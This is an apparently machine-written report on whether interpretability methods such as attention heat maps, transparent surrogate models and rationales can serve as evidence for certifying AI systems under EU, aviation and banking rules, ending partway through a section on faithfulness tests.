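# Interpretability methods as evidence for certifying AI systems

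## Certification, audit and three ways to explain a model

Certification is a formal decision by a responsible body that a system meets stated requirements for a stated use. An airliner, for example, must be certified before it carries passengers. Certifiers now also assess products that contain machine-learning models, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions written by a programmer. Engineers can't read these models like ordinary software, so developers often supply an explanation. The explanation may be a map of the words the model gave most weight, a small readable copy of a large model, or the model's own account of its reasons. Researchers call the study of such explanations interpretability. An explanation helps a certifier understand how the system reached its output only to the extent that it matches the process that produced that output, and nobody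 can tell whether it does just by reading it.

### What certification and audit decide

Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, publish the vocabulary that certifiers in many industries share. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines an audit as gathering information about an object and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the object meets specified requirements. Someone must set those requirements before the audit begins. An audit may end with only a report. In certification, someone also reviews the findings, decides whether they demonstrate that the object meets the requirements and, if they do, issues a statement confirming this. The statement has a defined scope, and its issuer can suspend or withdraw it when the object stops meeting the requirements. It is not by itself a legal guarantee.

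The name of the result depends on who issues it. ISO/IEC call a developer's statement about its own product a declaration, and they treat a consultant under the developer's control as part of the developer. A purchaser who examines the product is a second party. Certification in the strict sense requires a third party that is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the product. Accreditation bodies check that certifiers are competent and impartial. In everyday usage, "certification" also covers the approvals that an aviation authority issues under its own powers.

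Much of this machinery is new for AI, and some of it applies to organisations rather than models. ISO (2025) has published requirements for the bodies that certify "AI management systems", the policies and processes by which an organisation runs its AI work. A buyer learns little from such a certificate about whether a particular model behaves as its developer claims. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) does not cover the certification of AI products, but it reports a complaint that bears directly on explanations. Firms that examine AI systems say they lack access to information about them, which may include the training data or the model itself. In the United States, the federal agency NTIA considered product certification in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024). It concluded that a voluntary scheme could help buyers find their way around the market,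 but that requiring certification for every AI system would be impractical.

### From a claim to its evidence

An assurance case is a written argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it and answers the objections. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim concerns safety. UK regulation requires safety cases for nuclear energy, according to *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021). *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration encourages assurance cases for medical devices.

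A safety case usually has three parts, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines as follows. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of some object. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a test result. The argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim.

Suppose a hospital wants a model to read referral letters from family doctors and mark the urgent ones. The top claim might be that the model is acceptably safe for this job in this hospital. Nobody can test that directly, so the developer splits it into sub-claims. One might be that the patient's home address has no effect on which letters are marked urgent. As evidence, the developer offers a hundred letters with the words identified as influential coloured in, and the address is pale in all of them. The sub-claim follows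 only with the further rule that a pale word had little influence on the output. A certifier who doubts that rule has no reason to accept the sub-claim, however many coloured letters the developer provides.

A claim can also be about the explanation itself. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) describes a template by Ward and Habli for arguing that a given model is interpretable in a given context. The template's first step is to ask why the project needs interpretability.

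Safety cases were developed for machines that engineers build to a specification, where the same input gives the same output and designers can list the likely failures in advance. Lee and colleagues point out that modern AI systems do not meet most of these conditions. Developers discover what a large model can do after training it, and when a product relies on another company's model, that company may change it without notice. Both problems make knowledge of the model's internals more attractive as evidence, but also harder to keep up to date.

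### Why requirements do not trace to weights

Conventional safety engineering shows that a system works for the right reasons by tracing every requirement to the part of the design that fulfils it. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) describes a trace that is just a comment above a function with the number of the requirement it serves, such as REQ_123. Traces help engineers find code that serves no requirement, which may be doing something unwanted, and requirements with no code, which someone has probably forgotten. Engineers first refine broad requirements into low-level ones, concrete enough for a programmer to write the code with no further information. DO-178C, the main standard for aviation software, requires traces through all these layers.

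A neural network's code is a short, fairly uniform series of arithmetic operations. What the network does depends on its weights, often millions or billions of numbers set by a training algorithm. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) describes mapping those numbers to specific functions of the model as practically impossible. Software engineers usually check their tests by measuring how much of the code the tests run, since a branch that was never run may hide a fault. This check is of almost no use for a neural network, because a single random input can run all of its code.

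Aravantinos and Diehl attribute the difficulty to the kind of task people choose neural networks for. If engineers could break "recognise a pedestrian" into precise steps, they could program those steps. They train a network because nobody has managed to do so, which leaves them with no low-level requirements to trace the weights to. Aravantinos and Diehl propose tracing the weights to what determines them instead: the training data, the network's architecture and the settings of the training run. This gives an auditor a good record of where the model came from, but not of how it handles a given input.

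None of this rules out certification. DO-178C grades software by the harm its failure could do, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no safety effect), and Dmitriev and colleagues argue that a network can meet every objective at level D, where low-level requirements are not needed. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, instead proposes "learning assurance" in the second issue of its Concept Paper on machine learning (2024). This approach shifts attention to the quality of the data, the learning process and the model's performance on new inputs. At first, EASA would not allow components at the two most demanding assurance levels to use models that learn from labelled examples. A third issue, which EASA (2026) put out for comment in June, extends the guidance to more techniques and to more autonomous systems.

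The 2024 paper also names certification authorities among the people who need explanations. It defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results. Most explanation methods give understandable information without much trouble, but reliable information is harder to give.

### Attention weights, transparent copies and rationales

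Attention weights come from inside the model. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, turns a text into a row of positions, roughly one per word or piece of a word, and holds a list of numbers (a vector) for each. To update one position, the network computes a score s for every position it may draw on and converts the scores into weights by the rule αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)). Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network then forms the weighted sum α₁v₁ + … + αₙvₙ, where the v's are vectors computed from the positions. Several "heads" do this side by side in each of many layers, so one text yields many tables of weights, and someone has to choose which to show. *Beyond Topical Similarity* (2026), for example, takes the final-layer weights that run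 from a special summary position to the words, averages them over the heads, and rescales them. The result is usually shown as a heat map, the text with its words shaded by weight. Making one requires access to the model's internal values while it runs, which a customer who only sends text and receives answers does not normally have. Each map covers one input, and so one decision.

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer or auditor runs the teacher on a large set of inputs, records the outputs, and trains the student on the pairs. Companies often do this to get a cheaper model, but a student meant to explain the teacher must be a transparent copy, simple enough to read. It could be a decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions) or an additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature of the input.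 For the hospital, it might be a one-page tree whose first question is whether the letter mentions chest pain. The method requires no access to the teacher's internals, only permission to query it many times and a suitable set of inputs. The copy usually represents the whole model, so Ward's *Interpretability techniques* classifies it as a global explanation. *Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems*, by Denzel, Brunner and colleagues, calls these copies surrogates and includes ones that approximate a model only around a single input.

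A rationale is a reason, in natural language, for a single decision. One sort consists of words selected from the input, such as the two sentences of a referral letter that supposedly determined the decision. Developers commonly build models to select these words, and *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) contrasts such models, which learn to select a rationale along with their output, with post-hoc explanation of models that were not built to be readable. The other sort is free text that the model writes, either after the answer, as a justification, or before it, as what researchers call a chain of thought. Free text requires the least access of all, since anyone who can read the model's output can read its reasons, provided the supplier displays them.

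### Faithfulness and plausibility

All three artefacts can look right and be wrong. The standard terms for this come from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, who did not coin them but insisted on keeping them apart. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation convinces a human reader. Faithfulness is the degree to which it matches what actually produced the model's output. (Auditors should watch the first word, because ISO/IEC also use "plausibility" in their definition of validation, for something else.)

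Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that helps users while giving them false explanations. It shades words in a text, supposedly by their importance to the model's answer. In fact, it shades random meaningful words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use the system will make better decisions, because shaded punctuation looks silly and makes them suspicious of the answer. A study of user performance would therefore favour the system, even though the shading has no connection with how the model reached its answer.

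The same authors consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since an absurd one would at least make the judge suspicious.

Two of their conclusions are important to a certifier. First, human reviewers cannot establish that an explanation is faithful by judging how good it looks. If they already understood the model, they would not need the explanation, so they end up rating its plausibility. Second, a developer's claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other claim, even if the model was designed to explain itself.

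Jacovi and Goldberg also think it is a mistake to demand perfect faithfulness. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will differ from the model on some inputs, and a determined critic can nearly always find one. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. That suits certification fairly well, since a certificate covers a stated use. But the developer then has to show that the explanation holds across that use, not just for a few well-chosen letters.

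### Three claims an explanation might support

"This explains the model" is too vague for an assurance case. Suppose the hospital's model marks a letter urgent, and the developer offers an explanation. The explanation might support a claim about which inputs mattered, for example that the words "chest pain" in this letter moved the output and the address did not. It might support a claim about the rule the system follows, for example that the model marks as urgent any letter that mentions both chest pain and breathlessness. Or it might support a claim about the reasoning that took place inside the model, for example that it inferred from the symptoms that the patient might be having a heart attack and marked the letter urgent for that reason.

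Ward similarly distinguishes between methods that identify the important inputs to one decision, methods that approximate the whole model with a simpler one, and an actual understanding of how a model works. Heat maps and rationales made of selected words fit most naturally with claims about inputs, and transparent copies with claims about the model's rule. A free-text rationale usually reads like a report of the model's reasoning. But the way an explanation reads is not evidence that it can support the claim, and developers and readers easily move from a weaker claim to a stronger one.

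Knowing which inputs mattered does not show the rule that relates inputs to outputs. "Chest pain" may have raised the urgency of this letter and may lower it in another, where the next words are "has resolved". Knowing the rule also does not show how the model reasons. Two programs can add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 by different methods. One adds them one at a time, and the other multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both return 5,050, and they agree for every other upper limit too. Jacovi and Goldberg found that some tests of explanations depend on an unstated assumption that rules this out, namely that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason alike. A developer who presents a decision tree as an account of how a network reasons relies on the same assumption and should have to defend it.

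A certifier does not always need the strongest claim. If the requirement is that a patient's address must not affect the ranking, the certifier does not need to know whether the model has anything like the concept of a heart attack. The model's reasoning matters when the hospital expects letters unlike any the developer tested. A rule that fitted the old letters may fail on the new ones, and knowing the process behind it would give the certifier some basis for predicting when.

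## Deciding what the explanation must prove

What an explanation must prove depends on the rule the system has to meet. Some rules only require the developer to document how the system works. Others require that a particular reader can understand an output, and a few also require, in effect, that the explanation be faithful. Lawmakers rarely use the word "faithful", so the certifier has to infer the standard from each rule's wording and purpose. No rule discussed here requires a particular explanation method or a minimum faithfulness score.

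### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems, which it defines with two lists. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and machinery. Annex III covers sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system, and some fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

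Article 11 requires the provider to prepare technical documentation about the model in general rather than any one decision. Annex IV lists the contents, which *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) summarises as the system's design, logic, parameters, performance and interpretability. A provider could meet much of this requirement with design records and test results. If the provider offers a transparent copy as its account of the system's logic, the assessor should treat that as a claim about the model's rule and ask how closely the copy matches the original.

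Article 13 requires the system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately". Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to interpret its output correctly and override it. A nurse who handles the hospital's referral letters, for example, has to know what an "urgent" mark means and when to distrust it. These articles mainly require understanding, but the word "correctly" in Article 14 also requires the explanation to reflect what produced the output. If the shaded words had little to do with the mark, the nurse would find the explanation clear and still misread the output.

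Article 86, which Górski (2026) reproduces in full in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" when a deployer makes a decision about them based on an Annex III system's output. The explanations must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not cover critical infrastructure, cases where other EU law already provides the right, or systems that are high-risk only under Annex I. If the hospital's model were high-risk only as a medical device, patients would have no claim under Article 86.

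The deployer must explain its own decision, and the model's output may be only one element of that decision. A truthful account of the procedure, such as "the model marked your letter as routine, and a nurse read it and agreed", could do much to satisfy the Article without any claim about the model's internals.

Sovrano and colleagues set a stricter standard by reading a requirement of "faithfulness" into all of these Articles, though none of them uses the word. They think an explanation under Article 86 should be short and include the inputs that influenced the output and no others, whereas the Annex IV documentation should be detailed. They score ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on such properties. ChatGPT produced the initial estimates, and the researchers changed every one after checking the literature. SHAP, a method that assigns each input feature a share of the output, gets 5 both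 for leaving out irrelevant inputs and for including relevant ones. Decision trees used as transparent copies of a model get 2 and 3, respectively.

Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high score does not prove compliance. Certifiers have another reason for caution, because the scores summarise what researchers have written about each method in general, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness shown for a particular model and task. Many companies seem to skip that step. The Burden of Proof's *Every Explanation Is a Simplification* describes SHAP charts and pictures of attention weights appearing in technical files as apparent evidence of compliance, without anyone having established when they are reliable. It recommends documenting each method's assumptions and limits, and the evidence that those assumptions hold for the system in question.

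Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, providers assess most Annex III systems themselves. A recruitment tool can therefore reach the market with what ISO/IEC would call a declaration, even if only the people who produced its explanations have examined them. The exception is biometric systems, for which a provider needs an outside body unless it has applied the EU's harmonised standards or common specifications. AI in Annex I products is high-risk only if product law already requires a third party to assess the product.

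These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI in Annex I products, the start date is now 2 August 2028.

### What the GDPR entitles a person to know

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this was a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in a recital, part of the law's non-binding introduction. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025.

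A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract worth €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached its result. The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. Neither the weighting nor the score could easily explain the refusal. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had not told her enough. The company provided nothing more, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the decision considered the company's duty fulfilled.

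CK went to court again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to hand over. The expert's list included the data about CK that the company had used, the mathematical formula, and the value assigned to her for each factor. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check whether the explanation was accurate, which amounts to the customer testing its faithfulness.

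The Court of Justice instead held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step satisfies that right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must enable her to understand which of her data it used and how, however complicated the process is. If it believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

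Of the requirements in this section, this one most clearly demands an explanation that is both understandable and faithful. A simple account of equal weighting fails if the company did something else. But the Court did not say how to check whether an explanation is faithful. It did not adopt the expert's list of other people's scores, and it dealt with the accuracy of CK's personal data under a separate right of access. In practice, someone with access to the system will have to check.

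The Court suggested that a national court might find an explanation sufficient if it tells the person to what extent a change in her data would have changed the result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. An example is "With €200 more monthly income, you would have passed." This is a claim about inputs, and an auditor can test it by changing the income in the record and running the model again.

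National courts had sometimes accepted less. Górski recounts that the Amsterdam court of appeal required only the weights a system gives to factors across all cases, and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. Such weights can mislead an individual. Income might carry half the weight overall even though a single missed payment decided that person's application. General weights alone seem unlikely to meet the 2025 judgment, which includes a right to an explanation of the result.

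The GDPR right applies only to solely automated decisions, but the Court reads that condition broadly. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, it held that an agency's credit score can itself be the decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, sets a lower threshold. Whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the borrower can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation, including the logic of that processing and its effects on the decision. Górski concludes that this directive, rather than Article 86 of the AI Act, governs explanations of credit scores.

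The United States has no general right of this kind. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit. The federal consumer finance regulator had issued circulars stating that lenders were not excused from this duty because their models were too complex to explain. It withdrew the circulars on 12 May 2025, but the duty remains because it comes from statute. A Colorado law requiring explanations of consequential decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027. A reason for refusing a loan is a claim about inputs, and it seems natural to read "specific reasons" as meaning the inputs that produced the refusal.

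### Engineers, pilots and investigators

The 2024 concept paper from EASA, the European aviation regulator, separates the explanations people need during development and after an incident from those they need while operating the aircraft. Engineers and certification staff have to understand the model well enough to find faults before it flies, and they have the time and training for a technical explanation. Investigators have to reconstruct what the system did before and during an incident, so the system must record the relevant data as it runs. Pilots may have only a few seconds to decide whether to follow the system's advice.

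One explanation will rarely serve engineers, pilots and accident investigators alike. A large decision tree might help an engineer look for strange rules but be useless in a cockpit. Investigators would learn little from an explanation generated after an accident if nobody had kept the inputs or the version of the model that was running. For pilots, the main danger is a plausible but unfaithful explanation, which may persuade them to follow bad advice. EASA's definition requires information to be reliable as well as understandable, which comes close to requiring faithfulness. It leaves the choice of method to the applicant, who then has to justify it.

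The concept paper is non-binding guidance. EASA took a more formal step in November 2025 by publishing its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07. The proposal responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and EASA hopes to extend it to further areas of aviation. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it classifies AI systems by how much authority they have, also adjusts assurance requirements to the safety impact, and treats explainability as one element alongside technical robustness and human oversight. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect this general framework to existing aviation rules, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

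### Banks' models and the ISO specification

Canada's financial supervisor, OSFI, treats AI as a source of risk to the institution that uses it. Its Guideline E-23, on model risk management, takes effect on 1 May 2027. In July, Friesen (2026) reported in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* that banks and insurers had less than a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions. The guideline itself is mostly about governance. Institutions must keep an inventory of their models, rate each by risk, and review and monitor the riskier ones more closely.

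All this is meant for the supervisor rather than the customer, and most of it calls for documentation. E-23 does not prescribe an explanation technique. A bank might satisfy a reviewer with performance tests and a clear statement of the model's limits. But if the bank relies on an explanation to show that a risky model is sound, the reviewer has good reason to ask for evidence that the explanation is faithful.

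Developers may also cite ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification on the explainability of machine-learning models. It describes methods and gives guidance on which ones suit the aims of different stakeholders at different stages of a system's life. Its stated scope does not include a minimum level of faithfulness. A developer who follows it can show that they chose a suitable kind of method, but must still show that the resulting explanation matches their model.

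### Explanations that comply without informing

A company may meet these requirements and still give the affected person no useful information. Górski calls technical explanations on their own a "regulatory fiction", meaning formal compliance with no real effect. Suppose a bank tells a loan applicant that being 55 contributed 40% towards the refusal. The applicant can't change their age, and may not know whether the bank was allowed to consider it. Górski also cites earlier experiments in which lawyers saw texts with highlights on the passages that most influenced a classifier, and were unsure how to interpret them.

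Górski's remedy is to require a justification that gives the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument that connects them to the decision. We ask a judge for legally sound reasons, not a record of neurons firing. A judge who relies on an expert witness must still give reasons for the decision rather than write that the expert has decided, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should do the same.

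This is a good account of what a borrower needs to argue with a bank, but a much weaker account of what the model did. Górski suggests that a language model could in principle write the justification from the case data and the output of explanation methods, with a layer of logical rules to guard against fabrication. The resulting letter could be clear and legally sound even if the model refused the loan for some other reason. A certifier could accept the letter as evidence that the decision is defensible, but the Court's words "actually applied" also require evidence that the letter describes how the model reached that decision.

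Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, consider a loan applicant who thinks a bank's decision is wrong and wants it overturned. They count a decision as correct if the bank's own risk limit would require it, given the true probability that someone with the applicant's features will repay. They prove that common explanation methods can't show that a decision is incorrect in this sense, even when the applicant's intuitions about lending are sound.

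A counterfactual explanation might tell a rejected loan applicant that a nearly identical person would have got the loan. If such similar people should receive the same decision, the model has made a mistake about one of them. But the mistake may be the other person's approval, in which case the refusal was right. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for two other methods, whose explanations show that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant's case. Most models make such errors, and finding one is a poor reason to reverse this particular decision.

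They recommend other kinds of evidence. An applicant might show that the bank had the wrong salary on file and that correcting it reverses the result, or might produce relevant facts that the model never considered. A third, less familiar kind is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the bank trains 100 models by the same process, varying only choices such as the random starting values, and all perform equally well. If 70 refuse the applicant and 30 approve, at least 30% of the models are wrong about this applicant, whichever decision is correct. In general, if a share p of the models approve, the chance of an incorrect decision is at least the smaller of p and 1 − p. The bank should take that chance of error seriously unless it has grounds for thinking its own model is better than the rest.

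Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR arguably already gives people a right to such evidence, since it lets them express their point of view and contest the decision. They admit that companies would face extra costs and might have to expose proprietary information. They deliberately leave aside objections on ethical grounds such as discrimination, but a counterfactual can be very strong evidence for those objections. If changing only the applicant's recorded sex reverses the decision, then sex affected it, whether or not the applicant would have repaid. The hospital's claim about home addresses can be tested in the same way, and one letter whose mark changes with the address is enough to refute it.

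Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, partly defend explanations. They agree that counterfactuals are a poor way to discover errors in data or computation. But lay people can understand them, since children develop counterfactual reasoning between the ages of five and twelve, and a company can produce them cheaply without opening up the model. Huang and Grote propose letting people choose and test a limited number of counterfactuals. This seems an improvement, because a company that chooses the example can choose a harmless one. An applicant who hears only about income would not learn that a different postcode would also have changed the result. Freiesleben and colleagues want people to have similar access to the model, so the two papers' practical proposals are more alike than their titles suggest.

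Huang and Grote also separate an individual's challenge to a decision from the question of whether anyone should use the model at all. They argue that ordinary people can't assess a model's reliability and shouldn't have to. Experts must do that through validation, audits and monitoring, and the public is entitled to assurance that they have. On this view, a certifier and someone refused a loan need different things, so an explanation that doesn't help one may still help the other.

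### Matching the evidence to the requirement

*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) surveyed several fields of European law and concluded that each requires different properties of an explanation. A developer therefore shouldn't expect an explanation prepared for one requirement to satisfy another. The paper also found that existing methods fall short most of all in correctness, which is roughly what this report calls faithfulness. The last column of the table is a judgement about what a careful certifier could accept, since the rules seldom specify this.

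| Requirement | What it demands | Kind of claim | Evidence a certifier could accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | Documentation | The model's general rule | Design records and test results; a transparent copy only with measured agreement across the intended use |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | An understandable output that staff can interpret correctly | Which inputs mattered, and when to distrust the output | Trials with real users, plus tests that the explanations shown to them match the model |
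| AI Act, Article 86 | An understandable account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | The system's part in the procedure; sometimes which inputs mattered | Records of the procedure; tests with changed inputs for any claim about the model |
| GDPR, after the 2025 judgment | An explanation both understandable and faithful | Which personal data the company used, and how | A plain statement that agrees with the deployed model when an auditor changes the data |
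| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | An understandable explanation of the logic and its effects | Which inputs mattered, and how | As for the GDPR |
| US credit law | Specific reasons for a refusal | Which inputs mattered | Tests that the stated reasons affected the result |
| EASA concept paper and proposals | Understandable, reliable and relevant information for each user | Varies with the user | Separate evidence for engineers, pilots and investigators, including recorded operating data |
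| Canada's Guideline E-23 | Mainly documentation and governance | Whether the institution understands and controls the model's risks | Inventory, risk rating, review and monitoring records |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Guidance on choosing methods | None about a particular model | Supports the choice of method; the developer must test the explanation separately |

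## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods. Eight had either not evaluated whether explanations were faithful to the model or had assumed they were, and fifteen said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. A certifier can do better with modest effort. The easiest tests only require running the model on altered inputs. Others require access to the weights or training new models, so it makes sense to leave them until the easier tests have failed to find a problem.

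### Erasing what the explanation highlights

An erasure test removes the inputs an explanation calls important and measures how much the output changes. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two scores for this that researchers still use. Let f(x) be the probability that the model gives to its original prediction for the input x. Then:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the highlighted part)

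sufficiency = f(x) − f(highlighted part alone)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because the model's confidence should drop when the inputs it relied on are removed. Its sufficiency score should be close to zero, because those inputs alone should produce nearly the same output. Some papers, such as *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), reverse the sufficiency scale so that higher is better, so an auditor has to check which convention a developer used.

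Suppose a bank's model gives a loan application an approval probability of 0.90, and the bank's explanation highlights two fields, income and debt. An auditor blanks out those fields and the probability falls to 0.55, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35. The auditor then restores them and blanks out everything else. The probability is now 0.82, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.82 = 0.08. The explanation looks good on both scores.

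Next, the auditor takes the original application and changes only the postcode. The probability drops by 0.12 to 0.78, so the postcode affects the output even though the explanation left it out. The sufficiency score could have missed this for two reasons. It measures the combined effect of all the omitted fields, so a field that raised the probability can hide one that lowered it. It also tests a blank postcode rather than a different one, and the model may give a blank about the same probability as the applicant's own postcode but give the new postcode a much lower one.

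Erasure also works poorly when inputs are redundant. If a referral letter mentions chest pain in its first line and again in its last, the first mention may be enough to make the hospital's model mark the letter urgent, yet removing it changes nothing. *Lost in Interpretation* describes this pattern, in which the highlighted evidence is enough on its own but the model could have reached the same answer from other words. A low comprehensiveness score therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored the highlighted part. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested this on six models in cases where each followed a known rule. When any one of several triggers was enough, a method that removes one input at a time was right about only 64 to 66% of its top-ranked inputs; the rest were not real triggers. Two versions of SHAP, which tries many combinations of inputs,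 reached 97 to 99%.

A comprehensiveness score of 0.35 cannot be called high or low without a comparison, and the simplest comparison is with a random highlight of the same size. DeYoung and colleagues scored random highlights on every dataset. They removed the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words in turn and averaged the results, which avoids having to defend a single cut-off. They also tested LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the outputs for many altered copies of one input. On a task of checking claims against source texts, LIME scored 0.212 for comprehensiveness and random highlights scored 0.034. On a harder task about clinical trials, where the underlying model performed poorly, LIME scored 0.006 and random highlights scored −0.001. A negative score means the model became more confident after the removal. The second result hardly supports any explanation, so a developer who reported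 only the first task would give a very flattering picture.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

If a bank trained its model only on complete loan applications, the model's output for one with the income erased may reflect how unusual the application is as much as the missing income. Many researchers have raised this objection to erasure tests. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) state it most carefully in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*.

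They concede that if the probability drops when the auditor removes a field, the removal caused the drop. But they object when people take the score to show how the model learned to use that field as evidence. They imagine a model trained to label single words as positive or negative. To test an explanation, someone replaces the word with a placeholder for missing text. Every erased input is now identical, and the model never saw it in training. The model's output for the placeholder, and therefore the score, depends largely on its random starting weights and the settings its designers chose.

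Hase and colleagues address this problem by also training the model on partly erased inputs. For each training example, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5 to 50% of the words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. *New Faithfulness-Centric Interpretability Paradigms for Natural Language Processing* (Madsen, 2024) takes a similar approach and reports that explanations were consistently faithful for models trained on randomly masked text. For ordinary models, faithfulness varied with the model and the task.

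A developer who wants to rely on erasure scores should train the model for them before certification, because an auditor can't do so later without changing the model under examination. The auditor can still avoid blanks. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) describes researchers who filled the gaps with a generative network or with values drawn from real data. For the loan, the auditor could replace the applicant's income with the incomes of many other applicants in turn and average the results. This is better than a blank, though it will produce some unrealistic combinations, such as a surgeon who earns €900 a month.

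### When the tests disagree

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also rank two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose the hospital's model marks a letter urgent if it mentions both chest pain and breathlessness, or both fever and a stiff neck, and one letter mentions all four. An explanation that highlights "chest pain" and "breathlessness" scores very well on sufficiency, because those words alone are enough for the model to mark the letter urgent. It scores poorly on comprehensiveness, because the other pair keeps the letter urgent when those words are removed. The scores are reversed for an explanation that highlights "chest pain" and "fever". Removing those words breaks both pairs, so the model no longer marks the letter urgent, but it wouldn't mark the letter urgent from those words alone either.

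Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure, infidelity. Infidelity applies to explanations that give each input a number for its importance. The tester changes the inputs, uses these numbers to predict how much the output will change, and compares the prediction with the actual change. Infidelity is the average squared error of these predictions, so lower is better.

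Shanklin and colleagues argue that the word "faithful" leaves several choices open, including which altered inputs to compare, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. These choices have to be based on the explanation's purpose. They examine a US bank's proposed procedure for choosing the reasons to put in a loan refusal notice, and find that the legal setting justifies some of its choices but not others. Choosing a test is therefore a substantive decision, and a developer who has already seen the scores can choose a test that the explanation passes. It seems sensible to require the developer to name the test, the method of removal and the pass mark in advance.

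Researchers disagree on how much to trust these scores. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) defends comprehensiveness and sufficiency because they take little compute and an earlier study found them better than four other measures at favouring the more faithful explanations. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, doubts that the measures are consistent with one another. It cites a finding that explanations that score best on one measure, the share of words a tester must remove to reverse a decision, may score worst on sufficiency. The survey also considers these measures unsuitable for free-text reasons, which have no highlighted part to remove. For highlights, comprehensiveness and sufficiency are a reasonable start if they are reported with a random baseline.

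### Changing one thing at a time

A counterfactual test changes one thing in the input and checks whether the output and the explanation change together. In the postcode swap, the probability changed but the explanation did not reflect the change, so the explanation was unfaithful about the postcode regardless of its erasure scores. This kind of test usually keeps the input realistic, since an application with a different postcode is still a complete application.

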